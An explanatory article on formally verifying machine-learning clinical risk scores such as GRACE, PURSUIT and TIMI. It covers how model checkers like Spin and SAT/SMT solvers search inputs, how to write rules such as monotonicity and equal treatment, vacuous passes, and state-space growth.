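# Formal verification of machine-learning clinical risk models, and how state-space growth limits it

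## Clinical risk models and what it means to verify one

A clinical risk model is a function that takes a patient's measurements, such as age, blood pressure and blood test results, and returns either an estimate of the risk of some event or a label such as "high risk" or "low risk". Doctors use these models to help decide who needs aggressive treatment and who can go home early. Formal verification checks by mathematical proof, before a model goes into use, that it obeys a given rule, for instance that a patient aged 90 or more with serious heart failure always gets the label "high risk". A program either proves that the model obeys the rule for every patient description within stated limits, or returns a description for which the model breaks it.

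Martins (2020), in *Verifiable Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, did this for GRACE, PURSUIT and TIMI, three scores that estimate the risk to patients with a threatened or actual heart attack. All three passed, but checking GRACE required going through about 50,000 times as many cases as checking PURSUIT, and GRACE is a small model by current standards.

### From point scores to neural networks

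The simplest risk models are risk scores, which give points for each risk factor, add them up and compare the sum with a threshold. Some scores are based on expert judgment. The HEART score, as Backus, Six and colleagues describe in *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* (2011), gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five elements that experts chose from clinical experience. For GRACE, PURSUIT and TIMI, researchers instead analysed the records and outcomes of thousands of patients statistically to find out which factors mattered. The TIMI investigators, for example, began with twelve candidate factors in 1,957 patients and kept the seven that remained statistically significant.

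PURSUIT shows most clearly in what sense a score can count as learned. Boersma, Pieper and colleagues (2000), in *Predictors of Outcome in Patients With Acute Coronary Syndromes*, analysed 9,461 patients from a drug trial, of whom 342 died within 30 days. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics into a probability:

probability of death within 30 days = 1 / (1 + exp(18.9294 − S))

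Here S is the weighted sum. Each year of age adds 0.0483 to S. ST-segment depression, a lowered stretch of the heart's electrical trace that suggests the heart muscle is short of blood, adds 0.5906. Each unit of systolic blood pressure subtracts 0.0127. A computer learned the weights of all thirty or so terms from data, by fitting the formula as closely as possible to the recorded deaths. Boersma and colleagues feared that the full formula was too complex for clinical practice, so they also published a simplified version that uses points.

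Larger models use similar inputs but replace the sum. A decision tree asks a chain of yes/no questions ("is the heart rate above 90?") and ends in a number or a label. A tree ensemble combines many such trees. A random forest averages them or takes a vote, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. According to the review *Acute coronary syndromes*, Wenzl, Kraler and colleagues trained GRACE 3.0 on data from 386,591 patients with XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program. *Machine learning redevelopment of GRACE, ACEF, and TIMI scores for 6-month mortality* notes that it still takes the original eight inputs. In *Machine Learning–Based Risk Prediction of In-Hospital Mortality*, random forests also predicted death in hospital better than GRACE did. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed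 by a simple non-linear function, and a single weight usually has no clinical meaning. A doctor can spot a mistake in the TIMI table by reading through it, but nobody can reliably check hundreds of trees or thousands of weights that way.

### GRACE, PURSUIT and TIMI

All three scores concern acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and unstable angina (chest pain from too little blood reaching the heart, often a warning of a heart attack). The versions below are the ones Backus and colleagues describe.

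| Score | What it predicts | Risk factors | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Death in hospital, or within 6 months | Age, heart rate, systolic blood pressure, creatinine, Killip class, cardiac arrest at admission, ST-segment deviation, raised cardiac markers | 372 |
| PURSUIT | Death, or death or heart attack, within 30 days | Age, sex, severity of angina, signs of heart failure, ST-segment depression | 18 |
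| TIMI | Death, heart attack or urgent need to restore blood flow, within 14 days | Age 65 or over, three or more classic risk factors, known coronary disease, aspirin in the past week, recent severe angina, raised cardiac markers, ST-segment deviation | 7 |

Creatinine is a blood measure of kidney function, Killip class grades heart failure from I to IV, and cardiac markers are substances that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

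TIMI gives one point for each "yes" to seven yes/no questions. The event rate rises from 4.7% among patients with zero or one point to 40.9% among those with six or seven, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The TIMI Risk Score for Unstable Angina/Non-ST-elevation MI* (2010). Scores of 0 to 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as intermediate, and 5 to 7 as high. The label changes abruptly between four and five points, but the risk rises gradually, from 19.9% to 26.2%, according to MSD Manuals' *Risk of Adverse Events at 14 Days in Unstable Angina or NSTEMI*. The seven answers can combine in only 128 ways, so a person could check TIMI by hand. PURSUIT is nearly as small, and age alone can supply 12 of its 18 points.

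Four of the eight inputs to the GRACE score are numbers. The original paper, *Predictors of hospital mortality in the global registry of acute coronary events* (2003), fitted a logistic regression to 11,389 patients, 509 of whom died in hospital. Cardiac arrest on arrival multiplied the odds of death by 4.3, ST-segment deviation by 2.4 and each ten years of age by 1.7. The score divides each numerical input into bands and assigns points to each band. With the point table in *Machine learning models' assessment*, a 62-year-old gets 55 points for age, 13 for a heart rate of 95, 37 for a systolic pressure of 130, 8 for a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dl, 30 for ST-segment deviation and 15 for raised cardiac markers, for a total of 158. The patient is classed as high risk if the threshold is 158 or lower, and as low risk otherwise.

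The choice of threshold is not fully settled. The GRACE investigators set no risk categories, according to Backus and colleagues, and the sample code in Martins uses 145. The point tables also differ. Martins gives 15 points for ages 40 to 49, while the table used above gives 18. A proof holds for one table and one threshold, so changing either requires running the check again.

### Verification, validation and testing

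Martins distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it is the right system for the problem. Validating a risk model means comparing its predictions with what happened to real patients. The usual measure is the c-statistic, the chance that the model gave a patient who had the event a higher risk than a patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. GRACE scored 0.83 on the patients used to derive it, 0.84 on 3,972 later registry patients and 0.79 on 12,142 patients from a separate trial. TIMI scored 0.65, on an outcome that was broader and harder to predict.

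Verification checks whether a finished model obeys a rule, which is a precise statement about the model's inputs and outputs. It does not use patient outcomes. A model that labels everyone "low risk" obeys the rule that worse kidney function never lowers the predicted risk, but it is useless as a predictor. A model can also predict well on average and still break a rule that any cardiologist would insist on.

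The published PURSUIT formula seems to contain such a case. Boersma and colleagues report that earlier bypass surgery multiplies the odds of death by 1.44, while earlier angioplasty (the widening of a narrowed artery with a balloon) multiplies them by 0.51. The formula in their appendix appears to swap the two weights, adding 0.3771 to S for angioplasty and subtracting 0.6552 for bypass surgery. As printed, it therefore lowers a patient's predicted risk if they have had a bypass. Only 12% of the trial patients had had a bypass and 13% an angioplasty, so the error might hardly change the c-statistic, but the formula would immediately fail a check of the rule "a past bypass never lowers the risk".

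Testing means running the model on sample patients and checking the results, so it can find faults only in the cases someone tries. None of the 460 patients in the Coimbra data had a cardiac arrest on arrival or was in Killip class IV, so tests on those patients would have missed a wrong number of points for either. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, define formal verification as mathematical reasoning about a system's behaviour that guarantees a stated property. For a risk model, the guarantee covers all patients whose values fall within the input range, which is set by the lowest and highest value of each input included in the check, even if the hospital has never seen such patients.

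### How a model checker searches

Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, invented model checking in the 1980s (Urban and Miné, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, 2021). Engineers first used it on hardware designs and communication protocols. The "model" in the name is a description of the system being checked, not a risk model. A model checker is a program that tests a rule by exploring every reachable state of that description. A state consists of a value for every variable and the position reached in the program being checked. One part of the checker computes which states can come next, and another tests each of them against the rule.

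A toy score with two inputs illustrates the search. Age can be 30, 50 or 70, and ST-segment deviation can be "no" or "yes". Patients under 40 get no points for age, those aged 40 to 59 get 1, and those 60 or over get 2. ST deviation adds 2 points, and a total of 3 or more means high risk. The program picks an age, adds the points for it, picks a value for ST, adds those points and compares the total with 3. Each of the 25 entries below is one state.

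```
           pick age    add points   pick ST     add points   compare
start --+-- age 30 ---- sum 0 --+-- ST no  ---- sum 0 ------ low
        |                       +-- ST yes ---- sum 2 ------ low
        |
        +-- age 50 ---- sum 1 --+-- ST no  ---- sum 1 ------ low
        |                       +-- ST yes ---- sum 3 ------ high
        |
        +-- age 70 ---- sum 2 --+-- ST no  ---- sum 2 ------ low
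                                +-- ST yes ---- sum 4 ------ high
```

Suppose the rule is that every patient with ST deviation is labelled high risk. The checker follows the top branch to its end and finds a 30-year-old without ST deviation, to whom the rule does not apply. It then returns to the last choice and takes the other branch, which leads to a 30-year-old with ST deviation, a sum of 2 and the label "low". This breaks the rule, so the checker stops after nine states and prints the counterexample (age 30, ST yes) and the path that led to it. A tester who had tried four of the six possible patients could easily have missed this one.

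The counterexample could mean that the score gives young patients with ST deviation too few points, or that the rule is too strict. If a cardiologist decides the rule is too strict and limits it to patients aged 50 and over, the checker finds no violation. It has to visit all 25 states to prove this, whereas it needed to find only one bad state to produce the counterexample.

A checker can also find gaps that no one wrote a rule about. If the programmer leaves out the line for patients under 40, a program in an ordinary language such as Python adds nothing and continues. In the input language of Spin, the open-source model checker that Martins used, a program halts at a choice in which no condition holds. The search then stops at age 30 and reports a patient who never gets a label.

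### The whole range or one patient

These searches are examples of global verification, which either proves that a rule holds for every input in the range or refutes it. Local verification checks whether a rule holds for all inputs close to one given patient, and the rule is usually that the label stays the same. If "close" in the toy score means up to 20 years older or younger with the same ST value, a 70-year-old with ST deviation passes, because a 50-year-old with ST deviation is also high risk. The 50-year-old fails because the label changes to "low" at age 30.

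Global checks are mostly run at design time, before the model goes into use, when a computation can take several hours without doing harm. Local checks are small enough to run at run time, while doctors are using the model on patients. Martins ran one for each patient and marked the label as "not confident" whenever Spin found a close neighbour with the opposite label. A hospital can also run local checks on old records at design time.

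A verification method is sound if it never reports a false proof, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time and memory. Urban and Miné count model checking as both, but only with respect to the description that the checker receives. If someone copies a point table wrongly, the proof applies to the wrong table. Incomplete methods may end without an answer or raise a false alarm about a correct model, but they can often handle larger systems.

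Spin lists states one by one, but SAT and SMT solvers don't have to. A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and an SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic. To check the first rule on the toy score, the solver takes a formula describing a patient who breaks it: age between 30 and 70, ST deviation present, and sum below 3. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they are a counterexample, and if it shows that none exist, the rule holds. The solver doesn't have to check ages 30, 31, 32 and so on separately, because the condition "age below 40" covers them all, including fractions of a year.

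For a checker that does list states, adding a third yes/no input to the toy score would raise the number of states from 25 to 55. Keeping the original two yes/no inputs but letting age take every whole year from 30 to 70 would raise it from 25 to 329. This multiplication is called state-space growth, or often state explosion, and it limits how large a risk model such a checker can verify before it runs out of time or memory.

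## Choosing the rules and the input ranges

A model checker or solver tests only the rules and ranges it is given, and a mistake in either can make a proof worthless. Martins wrote six rules for the Coimbra scores, which the next section works through. In the formulas below, x stands for one patient's inputs, f(x) for the model's risk estimate or label for that patient, and D for all patient descriptions included in the check. An arrow means "if ... then".

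### Five kinds of rule

The most basic rule is that every patient gets an answer:

for every x in D: f(x) = "low risk" or f(x) = "high risk"

Point tables can easily break the rule that every patient gets a label. If a table lists creatinine bands of 0.4 to 0.79 and 0.8 to 1.19 mg/dl, a laboratory value of 0.795 falls into neither band, and the patient may get no label. For a model that returns a probability, the corresponding rule is that the output f(x) lies between 0 and 1.

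An if-then rule fixes the output for a whole group of patients:

for every x in D: condition(x) → f(x) = "high risk"

A rule's condition might be "aged 90 or more with serious heart failure". *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, Gisolfi's 2022 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, uses similar rules for critical care, such as "if blood oxygen is 75% or lower, report a high-severity event". These rules are easy to read but also easy to get wrong. The thesis's table gives one rule as "heart rate ≤ 130", while the charts of the results have "> 130". Taken literally, the table's version would require an alarm for every patient with a normal heart rate.

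Monotonicity means that raising a harmful factor never lowers the predicted risk:

for every x and x′ in D: (x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and all other inputs are equal) → f(x′) ≥ f(x)

Here xᵢ is the value of the harmful factor, for example creatinine. The condition "all other inputs are equal" is essential. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) gives a monotonicity formula without it. A model that satisfied that formula as printed could not use any input except xᵢ, because two patients with the same creatinine would need the same risk whatever their ages.

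Many measurements are dangerous at both ends of their range. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia model trained on hospital records. Its predicted risk was low for body temperatures from 36 to 40 °C, somewhat higher below 36 °C and much higher above 40.5 °C. A monotonicity rule for temperature therefore needs a limited range, such as 40 °C and above.

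For models that return only a label, *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski, 2024) uses a looser definition of monotonicity, under which the label may change at most once, in either direction, as the factor rises. The solver searches for three increasing values of the factor at which the label goes low, high, low or high, low, high. This check catches models whose label switches back and forth, but it would pass a model whose label changes from "high" to "low" as creatinine rises.

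Global robustness means that no two similar patients get very different risks:

for every x and x′ in D: distance(x, x′) ≤ ε → the difference between f(x) and f(x′) is at most δ

The number ε sets how similar the patients must be, and δ sets how far their risks may differ. For the PURSUIT formula, a limit on the difference in risk can be calculated by hand. If two patients differ only by up to two years of age and five units of systolic pressure, their sums S differ by at most 2 × 0.0483 + 5 × 0.0127 = 0.16. On the logistic curve, a change in S changes the probability by at most a quarter as much, so their predicted risks differ by at most 4 percentage points.

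Boetius and Leue point out that if the same rule is applied to labels instead of probabilities, only a model that gives everyone the same label can satisfy it. A 60-year-old must get the same label as a 61-year-old, who must get the same label as a 62-year-old, and so on for every input. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by requiring equal labels only when the model's confidence in at least one of the two patients' labels exceeds a set level, so the label can still change where the model is unsure. For a point score, distance from the threshold could replace confidence, so that only patients at least 20 points above or below the threshold would have to keep their label.

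Equal treatment means that changing only a protected attribute, such as sex or race, leaves the output unchanged:

for every x and x′ in D: (all inputs except sex are equal) → f(x) = f(x′)

Gisolfi checked tree ensembles trained on census data in this way and listed every type of counterexample. One model had 1,386 ways for a white man to get a more favorable prediction than an otherwise identical white woman, and 25 for the reverse. The rule is harder to apply in medicine, because sex can be a real risk factor. PURSUIT gives points for sex by design, so it would fail. GRACE and TIMI do not take sex as an input, so they pass without any check, although they could still be less accurate for women than for men.

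Monotonicity, global robustness and equal treatment all compare two patients, so checking them requires two copies of the model, which roughly doubles the number of variables. For a checker that lists states, this can square the number of cases. The toy score, with three ages and a yes/no answer for ST deviation, has 6 possible patients but 36 pairs. Rules that change a single input are much easier to check, because the two patients share all other values. To show that a higher age never lowers the toy score, a checker only has to compare age 30 with 50 and 50 with 70, each with and without ST deviation. If neither step lowers the score, going from 30 to 70 can't lower it either. For neural networks, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as checking robustness, so the same solvers can do both.

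### Setting ranges and coding the inputs

The best input range is the set of values that the software accepts. If the entry form rejects ages below 18 and above 110, a proof for ages 18 to 110 covers everyone who can get a score. The lowest and highest values in the training data are easy to look up, but they usually make the range too narrow, since a hospital will eventually admit someone older or sicker than any patient in the data.

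*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) lists all the input ranges it uses for the Transplant Benefit Score, which the UK introduced in 2018 to match donated livers to patients. For example, age runs from 30 to 80 and blood sodium from 125 to 145. A result for these ranges does not cover a patient with a sodium of 120.

Categorical inputs need extra conditions. Killip class can enter a model as a single number from 1 to 4, but then the range must allow only whole numbers, or a solver may return a patient in class 2.5. It can also enter as four yes/no inputs, one per class, of which exactly one must be "yes". The meaning of some codes depends on other inputs. For example, the Transplant Benefit Score has a single code for "0 or 1" tumours, which means one tumour if the patient's primary disease is cancer and none otherwise.

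Missing values can cause errors that are harder to notice. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that nobody measured it or that somebody assumed it was normal. The data contain no heart rates between 40 and 120. If the input range for heart rate runs from 0 to 200, a monotonicity rule will compare "not measured" with a heart that has almost stopped. If a hospital later enters a normal rate as 80, the model will have had no training data near that value. A separate yes/no input for "heart rate measured" distinguishes a missing heart rate from a measured 0, but the model still has no data between 40 and 120.

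In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) scored 1,200 synthetic emergency cases with six clinical calculators and found that treating missing findings as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. The paper's alternative is to allow "unknown" as a value and compute every score that is still possible. A patient with 2 known HEART points and an unknown troponin (a cardiac marker worth 0 to 2 points) could score 2, 3 or 4, and 4 is no longer low risk.

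A model that accepts "unknown" needs a rule for it. One cautious option is that an unknown value never leads to a lower risk than any real value would:

for every x in D and every possible value v: f(x with input i unknown) ≥ f(x with input i = v)

Vera Zúñiga assigned patients the highest category still possible when missing information could not be obtained. In simulations where the clinician sometimes gave no answer or a wrong one, this cautious rule put 9.6% to 12.9% of patients in too high a category.

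Limiting each input to a range still allows impossible patients, such as one whose diastolic blood pressure is higher than their systolic. Further conditions on D can exclude them. For example, Cheon and colleagues require that any patient with two or more tumours has cancer as the primary disease, and that any patient with cancer as the primary disease has a tumour size above zero.

These links also affect monotonicity rules. A patient who "gets cancer, with all other inputs equal" would have cancer and a tumour of size zero, which the conditions forbid. So the rule has to let the disease code, the number of tumours and the tumour size change together.

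Excluding a combination of inputs from the proof is safe only if the software also rejects it. If a nurse types the systolic and diastolic blood pressures in the wrong order and the form accepts them, the model will score an impossible combination, and the proof will not cover the result.

### All combinations, or only those near the data

Even after these exclusions, most combinations in D may not resemble any patient in the training data. Gisolfi had this problem with two tree ensembles for critical care. Over the full range, neither model satisfied any of the six if-then rules. Gisolfi then checked only boxes around the 837 training samples, extending 0.08 or 0.25 standard deviations to either side of the sample in each input. Within these boxes, some of the rules held at suitable alarm thresholds.

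Boxes of this size cover very little of the input space. If every input range is six standard deviations wide, a box that extends 0.25 standard deviations to either side covers one twelfth of each range. With four inputs, 837 such boxes cover at most 4% of all combinations, and with eight inputs they cover at most 0.0002%.

They leave out some clinically important cases. A check limited to the neighbourhood of the Coimbra records, for example, would not cover patients with a cardiac arrest on arrival.

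A check of all combinations covers these patients, but it can also return many counterexamples that no hospital will ever see. When Gisolfi searched for unfair treatment over the full input range, one type of counterexample dominated the results. The mix was more even near the training data, which suggests that much of the dominant type came from regions without real people.

In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe a compromise for neural networks. An algorithm groups similar data points that share a label, and a solver then proves that the network gives the same label to every input within a certain distance of the group's centre. These "safe regions" should be larger than boxes around single points. Software can use them at run time to warn doctors when a new patient falls outside all of them.

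Trying the full range first makes sense. If the rule holds there, nobody has to decide what counts as "near". If it fails, clinicians can look at the counterexamples and exclude some for a stated medical reason, which is easier to defend than a distance of 0.25 standard deviations.

### Where the rules come from

One way to get rules is to ask clinicians. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, studied models that predict ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment, using records of 85,432 patients. A neural network and an XGBoost model both sometimes predicted better survival at a higher cancer stage, and the two learned very different curves from the same data. The researchers asked clinicians which inputs should steadily raise or lower predicted survival, then trained an XGBoost model to follow their answers,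 which did not hurt its performance. However, they looked for violations in curves averaged over all patients, which can hide faults that affect only a small group. A formal check avoids this by testing the rules for each possible patient separately.

Rules can also come from guidelines, which have the advantage of being written without sight of the model. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) took seven monotonicity rules from European risk tables for bladder cancer and applied them to an XGBoost model trained on 435 trial patients. For each patient, they worsened one input at a time and recomputed the risk of recurrence. Adding carcinoma in situ, an aggressive flat tumour, lowered the predicted risk in 90.2% of comparisons, and raising the tumour stage lowered it in 74.3%. The usual measures did not reveal these errors. A second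 model that obeyed all seven rules had a c-statistic of 0.723, compared with 0.718 for the faulty one.

Physiology can supply rules even where no guideline exists. Getting cancer is biologically implausible as a cause of longer life, yet the Transplant Benefit Score can predict that it lengthens a patient's life, because the score uses separate formulas for patients with and without cancer. The error matters because a longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's priority for a liver. Cheon and colleagues tested 1,000 simulated patients by random sampling, which gives statistical evidence but not proof. They found violations for 99.9% of patients under 39, 12% of those aged 40 to 59 and 74% of those over 60. They add that the test lacked the statistical power to confirm many of the violations it detected, so the 12% is probably too low.

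Rules can also come from the data or from the model itself. Gisolfi describes an algorithm that searches the data for boxes to use as candidate rules. This is quick, but a model trained on the same data will probably pass, and any error in the data becomes an error in the rule. The proof then shows little beyond how the model already behaves. Inspecting the model is more useful for raising questions. A solver can find every yes/no input that lowers the predicted risk for at least one patient, and a clinician can then decide which of those effects make sense.

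### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A rule-learning program trained on the same data produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

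The doctors on the project concluded that the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have turned away patients who needed to be admitted. The project's members could have fixed the asthma problem, but they gave up the neural networks because they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned.

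A monotonicity rule catches this fault in any kind of model:

for every x in D: f(x with asthma) ≥ f(x without asthma)

A solver would return a counterexample with two patients who differ only in asthma, where the one who has it gets the lower predicted risk. But someone has to think of the rule first. Asthma was an obvious candidate once the rule-learning program had found the pattern. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a model whose terms they could plot one by one, and saw that predicted risk also fell for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care.

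The model correctly predicted how often the asthmatics in its data died when hospitals treated them as they did in the 1990s. Caruana (2022) notes in a set of slides that the original model is correct for an insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The asthma rule is therefore a requirement for one particular use, which whoever writes the rule should specify.

In the bladder cancer trial, the fall in risk at higher stages was also in the data. The cancer came back in 45.1% of patients at the lowest stage and in 28.4% at the next, probably because doctors treated the more advanced tumours more intensively. By contrast, patients with more tumours had more recurrences, as doctors would expect, but the model still lowered the risk in 19.7% of the comparisons that added tumours. A violated rule can therefore reflect a treatment effect or a poor fit, and a clinician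 has to look at the data to tell which.

Repairing the model to pass the rule does not supply the missing knowledge. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Removing it satisfies the rule because the model then predicts the same risk with or without asthma, but asthmatics who stay at home are in much greater danger than other patients. The data cannot show how much greater because so few asthmatics went untreated. Similarly, carcinoma in situ became the least important of 18 inputs in the repaired bladder cancer model. Doctors who want the model to raise the predicted risk by a certain amount have to write a stronger rule and get that amount from another source.

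### Rules that pass because their "if" part never occurs

An if-then rule is true when no patient in D meets its condition. Suppose a doctor writes "if creatinine is above 200, the label is high risk", thinking in µmol/l, but the model takes creatinine in mg/dl. If the input range is 0.2 to 10 mg/dl, no patient in D has a value above 200, so the rule passes whatever the model outputs.

Engineers say a rule passes vacuously when it holds only because no input in the checked range meets its condition. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an estimate by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of rules typically pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that each such pass points to a real problem. The same mistake is easy to make in clinical checks. A rule about patients over 90 passes vacuously if the age range ends at 80, as does a rule about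 cardiac arrest if the check covers only inputs close to the Coimbra patients' data.

The test is simple. Keep the "if" part and replace the "then" part with something that can never be true:

for every x in D: condition(x) → false

If a rule still passes when its conclusion is replaced with "false", no patient meets its condition and the original proof is useless. If the new rule fails, the counterexample is a patient who does meet the condition. It is worth checking whether that patient is realistic, because a rule that applies only to absurd patients is hardly better than one that applies to none. On the toy score, the rule "if age is 80 or more and ST deviation is present, the label is high risk" passes because the only ages are 30, 50 and 70. It still passes with "false" as its conclusion, so the check detects the problem.

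A rule can also pass even when its condition makes no difference. A model that labels everyone "high risk" obeys every rule that ends in "high risk". Gisolfi notes that with the alarm threshold at zero, the tree ensembles satisfy all the critical-care rules because they raise an alarm for everybody. *LASA* (2025) gives a general test for parts of a rule that have no effect, which is to replace the part once with "true" and once with "false" and see whether the verdict stays the same. An if-then rule always passes when its condition is replaced with "false". When the condition is replaced with "true", a rule ending in "high risk" becomes "every patient in D is high risk". If that passes too, the original condition made no difference to the verdict.

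Commercial model checkers now run such tests routinely after a successful proof, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). People who write their own formulas for a solver have to add the tests by hand, including those for rules that compare two or more patients. For example, equal treatment of men and women holds trivially if D contains only men. The looser monotonicity rule of Stepka and colleagues needs three increasing values of an input, so it can never fail for a yes/no input such as asthma.

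## Checking a risk score with a model checker, step by step

Martins checked GRACE, PURSUIT and TIMI in the same four steps: writing the score as an ordinary program, translating it by hand into the input language of the model checker Spin, running Spin on every combination of inputs, and reading any counterexample. GRACE is the most instructive of the three because its point table has many bands where an error could occur.

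### Writing the score twice

The first version of the score is in Python. For each input, the program finds the band that contains the patient's value and adds the points for that band. It then compares the sum with the threshold, which is 145 in the sample code. With new variable names and most of the bands left out, it looks like this:

```
points = 0
if 40 <= age <= 49:
    points += 15
elif 50 <= age <= 59:
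    points += 29
# ... bands from 60 to 89 ...
elif age >= 90:
    points += 80
# ... the other seven inputs ...
high_risk = (points >= 145)
```

Spin cannot read Python. Løvengreen (2016), in *Introduction to SPIN*, traces the tool to Bell Labs, where Gerard Holzmann built it in the 1980s to check telecommunication protocols. Its input language, Promela, describes programs whose parts run side by side and wait for one another. A risk score has only one part, so the translation is short:

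```
int age, points;
bool high_risk;

active proctype Score() {
  select(age : 25 .. 100);
  if
  :: age >= 40 && age <= 49 -> points = points + 15
  :: age >= 50 && age <= 59 -> points = points + 29
  /* bands from 60 to 89 */
  :: age >= 90 -> points = points + 80
  fi;
  /* the other seven inputs */
  if
  :: points >= 145 -> high_risk = true
  :: else -> high_risk = false
  fi
}
```

The `select` line replaces a real patient's age. The Python code takes one age at a time, but Spin tries every whole number from 25 to 100. With one `select` line per input, Spin tries every combination of inputs. Each option in an `if` block starts with two colons. The condition before the arrow is the option's guard, which must be true for Spin to take that option.

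Although the two programs look alike, the translation can still introduce errors. Promela has only whole numbers, so creatinine has to be entered in tenths of a mg/dl. A value of 1.2 becomes 12, and the band limits are scaled the same way. Løvengreen recommends the smallest number type that fits, because this keeps the search small. The type `byte` holds 0 to 255, which is enough for an age but not for a GRACE sum. A sum that overflows usually starts again from zero, so a very sick patient with 300 points would end up with 44 and the label "low risk". The sample code avoids this by using the 32-bit type `int`.

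Spin's proof applies to the Python program only if the program matches the model Spin checked, and translating by hand doesn't guarantee a match. Martins, Barbosa and colleagues suggest in *Online Verification through Model Checking of Medical Critical Intelligent Systems* that a compiler could do part of the translation in future.

### The first run stops at age 25

Four commands run the check and show the result:

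```
spin -a score.pml     writes a search program, pan.c
gcc -o pan pan.c      compiles it
./pan                 runs the search
spin -t score.pml     replays the path to the error
```

The search ends with one error when run on the sample code with no rule added. The replay shows the value of each variable at the point where the program stopped, including an age of 25.

No guard in the first `if` block is true for a 25-year-old, so the Promela program halts there, as the toy score did at age 30. According to Promela's *if(3)* manual page, the block is waiting for a guard to become true. This suits communication protocols, where another process may change the variable, but a risk score has no other process, so the wait never ends. In Spin, this is called an invalid end state, meaning the program has stopped before its last line and cannot continue.

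The error was a false alarm. GRACE gives no points for an age under 40, so the Python program scored these patients correctly without a band for them. The checker reported age 25 only because it is the lowest value in the range, and any other age up to 39 would have caused the same error. The search stops at the first error by default, but options let it continue and record the others.

Martins repaired the Promela text by adding the option `:: else -> skip`, which does nothing and moves on. Martins and colleagues recommend adding such a line to every `if` block, which is convenient but hides cases that the other options should have covered.

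The point table in *Machine learning models' assessment* has a gap at age 80. It gives 73 points for ages 70 to 79 and 91 points for ages "> 80", which presumably means 80 or over. If a programmer copies the table literally and leaves out the `else` line, Spin stops at age 80 and exposes the mistake. With the `else` line, an 80-year-old gets 0 points instead of 91, and Spin reports no error. The table also has no band for a heart rate of exactly 200 or a creatinine of exactly 4.

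It is safer to write the missing band explicitly, as `:: age < 40 -> skip`. The program then adds no points for patients under 40, but still blocks on any age the programmer forgot to cover.

### Does every patient get a label?

For the reported runs, Martins chose these input ranges for GRACE:

| Input | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Age | 20 to 100, in steps of 10 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 50 to 250, in steps of 10 |
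| Heart rate | 30 to 250, in steps of 10 |
| Creatinine (mg/dl) | 0.0 to 4.0, in steps of 0.1 |
| Killip class | I to IV |
| ST-segment deviation, raised cardiac markers, cardiac arrest | No and yes |

These values give about 5.7 million possible patients. Spin found no invalid end state for any of them or for any PURSUIT or TIMI patient, and the largest of the three searches took less than 90 seconds.

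By then, every `if` block had an `else` line. As Løvengreen explains, Spin can take `else` exactly when no other guard is true, so a block that contains it can never get stuck. Nothing else in a point score can get stuck, so the three scores were bound to pass. Only the earlier runs, which stopped at missing bands, were informative.

The steps of 10 weaken the check further. If a programmer types `age <= 48` instead of `age <= 49`, 49-year-olds fall into a gap between bands, but the search misses the error because it goes from 40 straight to 50. Steps of 10 miss nothing if all the bands begin and end where they should, but the check is meant to find typing mistakes, which can move those boundaries.

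Martins advises that the entry form should block any value outside the input ranges. The creatinine range ends at 4.0, which patients with kidney failure often exceed, so a hospital that followed this advice could not score those patients. Extending the range would be better.

After a complete search, Spin also lists the program steps that no input reached. Debian's *Pan.html*, the manual of the search program, describes these steps as dead code. In a risk score, a dead step usually means a band that no patient can fall into, for instance because its limits were swapped, as in `age >= 59 && age <= 50`. For GRACE, the search reached all 187 steps. This result is stronger evidence about the bands than the absence of invalid end states, because an `else` line does not make the test for unreached steps trivial.

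### Does the same patient always get the same label?

Python tries the bands from top to bottom and uses the first one that fits. In Promela, if several guards are true, the program may take any of their branches, and Spin explores them all.

This difference can reveal overlapping bands. If a programmer writes the first band as 40 to 50 and the second as 50 to 59, Python always gives a 50-year-old 15 points, while Spin tries both 15 and 29. The search can therefore show that reordering the lines would change the Python program's answer.

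To look for such cases, Martins took the 460 patients in the Coimbra data one by one. A script computed each patient's label in Python and inserted it into the Promela text together with the patient's measurements. The last line of the text was an assertion, a condition that Spin tests whenever the program reaches it:

```
assert(high_risk == label_from_python)
```

Spin found no difference for any patient in any of the three scores. Because the assertion compares the Promela result with the Python result, this check also tests the translation, and it is the only step in the procedure that does.

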